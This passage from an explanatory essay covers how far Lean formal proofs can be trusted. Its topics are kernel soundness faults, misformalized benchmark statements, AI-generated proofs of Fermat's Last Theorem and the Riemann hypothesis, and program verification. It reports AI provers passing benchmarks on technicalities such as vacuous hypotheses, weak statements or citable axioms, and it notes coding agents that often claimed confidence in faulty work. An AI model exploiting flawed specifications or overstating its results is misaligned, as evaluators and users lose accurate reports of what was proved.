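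The entries are less varied than their number suggests. Some are two versions of the same program, such as the current official kernel and its daily development version. Others began as copies of existing kernels, such as the modified Nanoda described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, from earlier in the year. At least one recent entry was written from scratch, according to its page, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

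Some of the 97 rejections behind Nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs may not come from Nanoda finding the error. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site cannot distinguish between Nanoda rejecting a proof and failing for another reason, so it counts both as rejections. This does no harm to a user who treats any failure as a warning.

The official kernel and Nanoda give opposite answers in five of the 30 cases without an agreed answer. The Arena's maintainers know of no way to use such cases to prove a falsehood, and the cases rarely occur in practice. But they show that two careful authors can interpret Lean's rules differently in edge cases.

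As with planted defects, a perfect score covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. Breitner's February update reported that the official kernel, Nanoda and lean4lean passed all the tests the Arena had then, though not all at the same time. By the end of July, people had found soundness faults in all three.

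## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a kernel with no faults does not check whether the formal statement matches the theorem its author had in mind. Lean users call a mismatch *misformalization*. Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to formalize solutions to open problems, called it the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. The comment is from *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Jason Rute started in December 2025.

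### A hypothesis that nothing satisfies

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a case from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems stated in Lean. One Olympiad problem concerns an infinite word W, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with minimal period N. For example, the word …abbabbabb… repeats every three letters and no sooner, so its minimal period is 3. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" with this hypothesis:

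```
∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

The hypothesis is that no number N' below N is a period of W. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so N' can be 0. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word and no word satisfies the hypothesis.

A theorem of the form "if H, then C" is true whenever H is impossible, whatever C is. A language model could therefore prove this one in a few lines by deriving a contradiction from the hypothesis, without any combinatorics, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof. Changing the condition to 0 < N' < N repairs the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

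### Definitions with unexpected values

A Lean function must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib's authors had to choose a value for division by zero. They chose 0. This creates no contradiction, because theorems that would fail for a zero divisor exclude that case. But it changes the meaning of some statements:

```
∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

The statement that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, which defines division by zero to equal 0, so x = 0 works. The convention can also make a reasonable statement false. Most readers would accept that x/x = 1 and assume that x is not 0, but in Lean the claim fails for x = 0 because 0/0 is 0.

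Subtraction has a similar convention. The natural numbers have no negatives, so in Lean 2 − 3 is 0. One problem in FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 statements, concerns two sets of numbers. M contains every a² + 1 and N contains every b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains all of M and something more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes N:

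| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in the Lean version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1. In the Lean version, N lacks 2, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it.

### An audit of five benchmarks

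Both sets of problems are benchmarks for AI models that prove theorems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five such benchmarks with programs that search Lean statements for known hazards. When a program finds a division, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that the divisor cannot be zero, and reports the division only if that fails. Other programs search small values for a counterexample or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

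Across 13 released versions of the benchmarks, the programs reported 4,833 findings. They certified 398 of these as definite defects, such as statements with a counterexample. The versions overlap, so the totals count some problems several times and do not give an error rate. Here is one version of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Level | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
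| FormalMATH | Olympiad to undergraduate | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (version 2) | Olympiad | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | Undergraduate | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | Competitions and textbooks | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | Combinatorics | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench's high count has a particular cause. Nearly all its certified defects are axioms, which a model could cite instead of proving anything.

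The uncertified findings are warnings that someone has to examine. Across all versions, the most common were possible divisions by zero (1,518) and subtractions that might be cut off at zero (796). The team labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

A program of this kind can easily miss a condition that the translator left out, because the remaining statement may look normal. One Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and the conditions for equality, but the Lean version in miniF2F covers only the inequality. A group theory exercise asks for a special subgroup for some prime p, but the Lean version does not require p to be prime, so a model can prove the statement immediately by choosing p = 1. Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them, such as one in ProverBench whose formula has two variables swapped.

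Auditors can also misjudge such omissions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that a linear algebra exercise needs the condition that the space be finite-dimensional, which the Lean version omits. But the result holds for every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean version therefore differs from the textbook's but is true and slightly more general.

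The team also tested language models as auditors on 92 problems whose errors were already known. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. The audits cost about 15 cents a problem and are useful for choosing what a person should read first. Newer models may do better.

A second audit suggests that automatic checks find only a small share of the faulty statements. *Ground False* examines 367 formal statements from ProofNet and classifies 104 as mathematically false and another 100 as unfaithful to the original problem, though not false. Together these make up 56% of the statements. The programs of Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified five defects in the original ProofNet. The two audits may have used different releases, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. A label such as "formally verified" is therefore weak evidence that a statement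 matches its problem. *FormalMATH Benchmarking Formal Mathematical Reasoning of LLM* (Yu, 2025) applies that label to all 5,560 statements in its collection.

### How defects change reported scores

A false statement lowers a model's score because no model can prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and ran two provers, models trained to write Lean proofs, on both versions. Neither proved any of the original statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B proved two.

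A formal statement that is too weak raises the score. The provers' pass rates fell on a corrected version of ProofNet, which restores conditions missing from the original. Errors that raise the score can partly cancel errors that lower it, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

Scores also fall sharply when a model has to write the formal statement itself. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) gave credit only if the final proof matched the original problem, which was stated in words. The best combination of models succeeded on about 36% of problems. The best published rates for translating and proving separately were 97% and 69%, which would give a combined rate of about 67% if the two steps failed independently. Scoring the steps separately can hide translations that are wrong but easy to prove.

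### Questions to ask about a Lean proof

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard explains how to judge AI-generated proofs. Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles.

Fermat's Last Theorem itself makes a good test. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version that looks right:

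```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A correct version has to exclude zero. Anyone who knows Lean can spot the mistake quickly, since the statement uses only ordinary arithmetic. Even if nobody checked the statement, the mistake would come to light because nobody could prove it. But a statement that is weaker than intended can still be proved, so proving it would not reveal the mistake.

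Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of the theorem. When Buzzard tried to compile the code in a sandbox, the computer ran out of memory. Buzzard would not vouch for anything until the code compiled, which it did on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Some Lean code offered as evidence for a claim does not even compile. In January 2026, Kevin Buzzard recalled dismissing a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on the first day for this reason.

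Lean code that compiles can still rest on an unproved assumption. The Lean community's advice page for authors, *Did you prove it?*, therefore also tells them to confirm that `#print axioms` lists only the three standard axioms. It warns that checking whether work proves what its author claims is "more complex than it seems".

### Lean code that proves something else

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 presents a proof of every case of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive but lesser result. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy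 hypothesis, a question in topology, also fails to state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume it does. Buzzard adds that for many of the papers, nobody has yet compared the Lean statements with those in the paper, though there is no particular reason to expect mismatches.

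A correct formal theorem can also differ from the way people describe it. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a mathematical object, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and severe critic of the announcement, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem description does not accept without further properties. Lean cannot settle that dispute, because the official description is in English. Mathematicians have also debated whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, although its proof has passed several independent checkers.

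### When the written proof differs from the Lean proof

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a written proof into Lean, but the written proof wrongly factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead.

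Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

None of this casts doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept it and do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal and that OpenAI considers it possible its models found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to use the paper's lemmas in their own work cannot rely on the Lean check for any lemma it did not cover.

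Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. By their measure, the task is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but a person can still check a particular statement.

### Guidance for Erdős problems and other open questions

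The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, which are collected on a public website and have become a popular target for AI. In one early case, Harmonic's Aristotle system solved Problem 124 because the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof. The formal version of Problem 480 mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be non-zero.

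The people who run the site have since published advice on how to gain confidence in AI-generated proofs. Terence Tao, who drew attention to it in February 2026, thinks that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence if people use Lean correctly. Without supervision by a Lean expert, an AI-generated proof may be worthless for either of two reasons:

- It may use extra axioms or malicious metaprogramming.
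- Its formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets the claim go through on a technicality. Tao considers this a particular risk when AI also wrote the statement.

Lean's own tools can detect most tricks of the first kind, but only someone who understands the problem can deal with the second risk. For Problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

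Rute makes similar proposals for unsolved problems in general: clear public guidance on what counts as a Lean proof of a known problem, thorough testing of the comparator, and agreed challenge files, which state the theorem before anyone proves it. Rute wants these files to import only from Mathlib, so that readers have no other definitions to find and check. Rute would allow extra axioms, since an author may need to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

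These proposals come from a discussion and suit famous problems best. Timothy Chow pointed out there that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to handle, because it has no agreed formal statement and the average referee cannot easily tell whether the Lean version matches the lemma.

### Comparing the remedies

**Statements written beforehand.** When people write the formal statement in advance, the author of a proof cannot adjust it to make the proof easier, and the comparator can detect any change. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that Epoch AI did this for 68 Erdős problems by publishing the Lean statement of each conjecture with its benchmark. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges the drawback that a model must formalize its solution as well as find it. A bigger weakness is that statements written in advance can be wrong. The defective benchmark statements all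 existed before any model tried to prove them.

**Statements from Mathlib.** Mathlib's definitions have had far more scrutiny than new ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the library has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. People tend to discover a wrong definition when they try to prove familiar facts about it. Almost a year before Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elliot Glazer described Mathlib's formal statement of it as thoroughly scrutinized in Rute's discussion. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long, but a reader who trusts Mathlib's statement only has to confirm that the proof ends with it.

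Even a correct library definition may not be the one an author meant. Timothy Chow gives the example of the Fourier transform, which mathematicians scale in several ways. A formula that is right under one convention can be wrong by a constant factor under another. Chow also worries that treating Mathlib as the final authority could impose Lean's peculiarities on mathematics.

**A second formalization.** Two people can formalize the same problem separately and then try to prove their versions equivalent. Suppose a second author had defined N in the CombiBench problem as the smallest positive period. The equivalence proof would have failed, and both authors would have noticed the zero. But if both had forgotten about zero, their versions would have agreed. An AI model can easily produce the second version, but two versions from similar models may well share their mistakes, as separately written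 kernels sometimes do.

Proving that two formal statements are equivalent can take work even when both are right. The original ProofNet defined a "perfect set" through its cluster points, while a later version uses a definition since added to Mathlib. A mathematician would switch between the two without comment, but in Lean someone has to prove that they agree.

**Test lemmas.** An author can try to prove simple facts that should follow if a definition is right. For the CombiBench problem, the author could try to prove that the word …abbabbabb… satisfies the hypotheses about its period when N is 3. The attempt would fail at N' = 0. For the FormalMATH problem, trying to prove that N contains 2 would expose the faulty subtraction. Of the four remedies, test lemmas probably give the most benefit for the effort, since a person has to read only their short statements and can leave the proofs to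 an agent. But like planted defects, they catch only the faults that someone thought of.

These precautions work best together. Problems submitted to Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers should use mostly Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup, and people review each problem before accepting it.

### How much a person has to read

To check that a formal statement says what was meant, a person has to read the statement, every new definition it uses, and the definitions behind those, back to ones already in Mathlib. They can skip the proofs, however long. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the reading comes to a few lines.

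Other formal statements depend on far more code. Buzzard describes one of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which does not yet have the necessary definitions. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for reading a compiler, reading that code would take over 50 hours, before anyone considers a proof.

The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines affect the statement's meaning, and reading them at the same pace would take about 28 hours. They include the definitions of all the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Mathlib still lacks most of these groups. At the time of the post,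 Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

Buzzard considers the existence of the proof to be by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a mistaken definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof does not rule out a mistaken definition that added something to the list, because every simple group would still be on it and the theorem could still be proved.

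## Proofs of millions of lines and mass releases of results

Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis both have short formal statements in Mathlib that a person can check quickly. In 2026 Anthropic used Claude to produce proofs of both that are too long for anyone to read in full. OpenAI's release of hundreds of papers in October raised a different problem. Each paper has its own theorem, so someone has to compare each formal statement with the theorem as the paper states it in words.

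### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. A reviewer exposed a gap in an earlier version two months into an intensive check, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London began formalizing the theorem in 2024. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents completed a separate formalization in 11 days in August 2026.

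The agents followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p of 5 or more. The numbers would then define a curve, called the Frey curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

Wiles's argument shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Ribet then shows that a much simpler modular form must also exist. No such form exists, so there is no solution. A Lean proof must include every step of this in full, along with a large amount of twentieth-century mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain.

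In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. These failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the finished proof, or roughly 700,000 lines, excluding boilerplate (standard text that a program generates for each file).

The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng of Anthropic developed with a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me gives each theorem a card with its formal statement, a description in ordinary language and, eventually, a proof. Links between the cards show which theorems each proof uses. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. Once agents have written all three statements, one agent can prove A by taking B and C as given, while others try to prove B and C. An agent without a task can pick an unfinished card from this shared graph, so it does not have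 to remember the whole project.

Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files. To check a proof that relies on other results, Lean needs only the statements of those results and can skip their proofs, which may be thousands of lines long. The descriptions let agents search for results that others have already proved.

When agents divide the work this way, a false statement can waste a lot of work. If B is false, nobody can prove it, and any proof of A that relies on it is useless. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, which contains excerpts from the agents' reasoning, shows that these reviews could fail. On the last day, one agent argued that a lemma was true and approved it, but another worked out a case and found a counterexample.

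In a second lemma that day, a reviewer had cancelled a factor from both sides of an equation where the rules do not allow it. On a 12-hour clock, the same mistake would be to conclude that 1 equals 7 because 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2 o'clock. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they don't show how many false statements passed review. Any that did could waste time but could not make the final theorem wrong.

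People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, and occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote none of the mathematics. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof. The proof has about 13 million lines, 10.5 million without boilerplate.

Smaller projects need far fewer resources. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

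### Checking the Fermat proof as a whole

Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on 17 August. By then the platform had checked each card only on its own, assuming that the statements of the cards it used were true. Two cards whose proofs relied on each other would therefore both pass, even though neither theorem had been proved. An agent reporting the result that evening said that the theorem was proved on the platform but still needed an independent recheck. It was more careful than the coding agents described earlier, which often expressed confidence in faulty work.

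The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. A day later it built them as a single Lean project, which rules out circular reasoning because a theorem in Lean can use only results that come before it. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the standard three. Anthropic also ran the comparator and a copy of Nanoda slightly modified for speed, and both accepted the proof.

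Buzzard compiled the code independently, on a machine Anthropic provided, and concluded that it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. Because the proof has many layers that build on earlier ones, he also concluded that formalizations by AI are "now robust enough to be built upon". These remarks appear in Anthropic's announcement, but Buzzard leads the Imperial project and is well placed to judge.

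A wrong definition somewhere in the 13 million lines would not cast doubt on the theorem, because the theorem's statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If an agent had defined modular curves incorrectly, the proof would either have failed or have proved the same statement using the incorrect definition.

The intermediate theorems are less dependable for other uses, because the agents proved Ribet's theorem and several other famous results only in the special cases that the argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing these proofs as formalizations of the general theorems.

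### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalized version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

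Alpöge (2026) describes about six weeks of work with Claude. Alpöge set the direction and contributed early ideas, while Claude supplied much of the later argument, including parts in fields that Alpöge does not know well. The four-page announcement contains no conventional proof. Alpöge thought a written version would be routine to generate but too long and unreadable to be right to publish, and so released only the Lean code.

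The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Many news reports also said that a written version ran to 250,000 pages, a figure from a footnote in the announcement. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said three days later that this was a joke.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof on four grounds:

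- The formal statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- The official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. These proofs protect against faults that separately written kernels share, such as the extraction fault that affected both the official kernel and Nanoda until August. They do not cover the compiler and hardware used to run the checker, but a fault there would have to produce the same wrong answer on many different systems.

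Checking took little computing time. In tests by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The kernel lean4lean also accepted every file, although Sutherland had to raise a limit on computation for five. Compiling Lean code can take much longer than checking the exported proof. A full build of the Fermat proof takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

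The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. For the generalized version, people need to check further formal statements. Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* why the five main theorems in the code mean what they should. Rubinstein also used Claude Code to run separate checks, including a search of the source files for hidden assumptions. These checks finished on 21 November without errors.

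A proof in ordinary language can take far longer to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, but its rules require that the proof be suitably published, that at least two years pass and that mathematicians generally accept it. A successful computer check alone does not meet those conditions.

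### OpenAI's October release

According to Buzzard's post on Xena, OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code, although the 290 theorems with code mentioned earlier would be 40%. Of those 290, about 38 have code that does not state the main result. That leaves about 250 papers, roughly a third of the release, in which the Lean code may support the main theorem.

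A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error. Three retractions among roughly 400 papers without code are weak evidence of a low error rate unless specialists have read the other papers closely. Since one error affected three papers, some of the papers may share arguments, in which case mistakes could come in groups.

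When Buzzard wrote the post on 12 November, nobody had systematically checked the papers that do have code. For many of them, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statement matched the paper, that the code compiled, or both. Buzzard had no particular reason to expect failures, but at that point "comes with Lean code" meant only that OpenAI had released Lean files with a paper, not that anyone had independently checked them.

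The Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, yet it received more checks in a day than many of these papers did in a month. Dozens of volunteers checked it because it was famous, and they had one well-known statement to confirm. A script can compile hundreds of smaller projects and list their axioms, but comparing each formal statement with its paper takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject, and few of the papers are famous enough to attract such people quickly.

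### Certainty and understanding

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human yet understood it, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Mathematicians disagree about how much such a proof is worth.

Certainty is useful even without understanding. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Other work can also cite the result immediately. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a paper from the same month, lists both the Lean proof and Sutherland's verification files among its references.

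A checked proof can also be extended to new theorems. On 29 November the company Axiom announced an extension of Alpöge's method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses three additional axioms, which stand for published theorems. This result is less secure than the original because someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

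The main counterargument is that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. A proof that nobody understands does not yet provide either in a usable form. In late November, Understanding AI wrote that it was impossible to judge whether this proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

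The Association for Human Mathematics went further and objected to presenting such work as progress in mathematics at all. Other researchers dismissed the protest as professional self-interest.

An unreadable formal proof causes a much smaller loss of understanding for Fermat's Last Theorem than for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have studied Wiles's proof for three decades and can still read it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean code was at first the only complete record of the argument.

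Anthropic thinks a formal proof should not replace an explanation for human readers, but that formal proofs may be the only practical way for mathematicians to keep up with the number of results AI produces. Alpöge intends to learn and explain the argument, and expected much shorter proofs to follow quickly.

### Shortening the Riemann proof

The first shorter versions of the proof came five days after the announcement. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines.

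An AI agent can shorten a formal proof much more safely than it can rewrite scientific software. For rustar-aligner and CReSS, developers had to choose test data and decide which differences mattered. When the agent shortens this proof, the statements of the five theorems stay the same, and the kernel rejects the proof if the agent removes a necessary part. The agent can therefore try drastic cuts without risking an undetected error.

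Rubinstein checked the compact edition by 26 November. All 794 files compiled, and the comparator, on its strictest setting, ran the proof through six kernels in five hours. The comparator's sandbox could not run on the university's computers, but Sutherland ran the check with it and got the same result.

At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, one person would need about 87,000 hours to read the original, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The compact edition would take 380 hours, which is realistic, although dense Lean code probably takes longer per line than ordinary software. Someone who has followed every line may still not see the main idea.

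### Explaining the Riemann proof

Several groups have written accounts in ordinary mathematical language, all with substantial help from AI:

| Account | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Olga Holtz | 6 pages | A proof of the main inequality |
| Michael Rubinstein (second draft) | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
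| rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |

Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, shows how the Riemann hypothesis reduces to a single inequality. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the argument. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. A zero of the zeta function off the expected line would make the sum oscillate and produce large positive values. If a suitable average of the sum always stays below a certain limit, no such zero exists and the hypothesis is true.

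The six pages prove that the result holds if the average stays below the limit, but they don't prove that the average does stay below it. Holtz relies on the Lean proof for that step, which is the hardest part of the argument.

Rubinstein's guide also starts from an upper bound on a sum over prime powers and explains in more detail why it holds. According to Root.cz, one of the central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so if a separate argument shows that it is smaller than that, it must be zero. The proof constructs objects that are very highly divisible but limited in size, and it obtains the bounds it needs from this conflict. Rubinstein's second draft reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical language but does not fully prove any of them.

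The longer accounts are meant to cover every step. A team at the University of Zagreb, led by Siniša Slijepčević, used its own AI platform to write another account of the entire proof within a few days, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Slijepčević says the team also gave the argument a much clearer logical structure.

The short accounts leave gaps, and the complete ones are long documents written largely by AI. A mistake in one of these documents would not affect the theorem but could mislead a reader about why the theorem is true.

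### Code that Mathlib would not accept

A formal proof is easiest for others to build on if its results become part of Mathlib. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic had Claude assess whether its proof could be added. In the assessment, which Anthropic published, Claude concluded that the code would break many of Mathlib's rules.

Much of the code is duplicated. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file, and about a fifth of the lines are exact copies. More than 300 files restate the same basic lemma. The agents proved each card in isolation, which let them work in parallel but gave them little reason to share small results.

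The files are also hard to read and maintain. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before release because they mixed mathematics with notes about managing the project. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with only two files in Mathlib itself. When the team moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, about a quarter of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs.

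Mathlib also expects general theorems, while the agents proved the special cases they needed. It requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, which nobody can do for 13 million lines. Even acceptable code would have to wait, because Mathlib already had more than 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026.

These problems limit how far the code is "robust enough to be built upon", in Buzzard's phrase. Others can use the final theorem with confidence or extend the code as a separate project, but they would have to rewrite its definitions and general results to add them to a shared library.

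The Imperial project already works that way. Its members review every change and move general results into Mathlib as they go. Its current funding runs to 2029, and its goal for that period is a proof that still assumes some results from the 1980s. The agents' code could shorten that work because it contains working versions of modular curves, Hecke algebras and other objects that Mathlib lacks. The assessment recommends that people use these as a reference while writing their own.

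## Proving that programs meet a specification

Proving a program correct begins with deciding what theorem to prove, because few programs have an agreed statement of what they should do. Someone also has to write a mathematical description of the program, called a *model*, because a proof assistant works with definitions and not with a running computer.

### Proving a small compressor correct

Suppose a program shortens text by replacing each run of a repeated letter with a count and the letter, so that aaabb becomes 3a2b. A second program expands the result again. The specification is:

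expand(shorten(t)) = t for every text t

Nobody can test every text, but a proof can cover them all by *induction*, which builds longer texts from shorter ones:

1. The empty text shortens to nothing, which expands to the empty text again.
2. Suppose the equation holds for some text t, and add one letter at the front. If the letter matches the first run, that run's count goes up by one and the expander writes one more copy. If it doesn't match, the shortener adds a new run of length one, and the expander writes that letter followed by t. In both cases the longer text comes back intact.

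Adding letters one at a time can produce any text, so the equation always holds.

Like Jon Bentley's proof of binary search, this argument assumes that whole numbers can grow without limit. If the real program stores each count in one byte, the largest count is 255, and the count for a run of 256 letters wraps round to 0. The expander then writes nothing for that run. If the model includes the one-byte limit, step 2 fails at 256 and exposes the bug.

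### The Lean version of zlib

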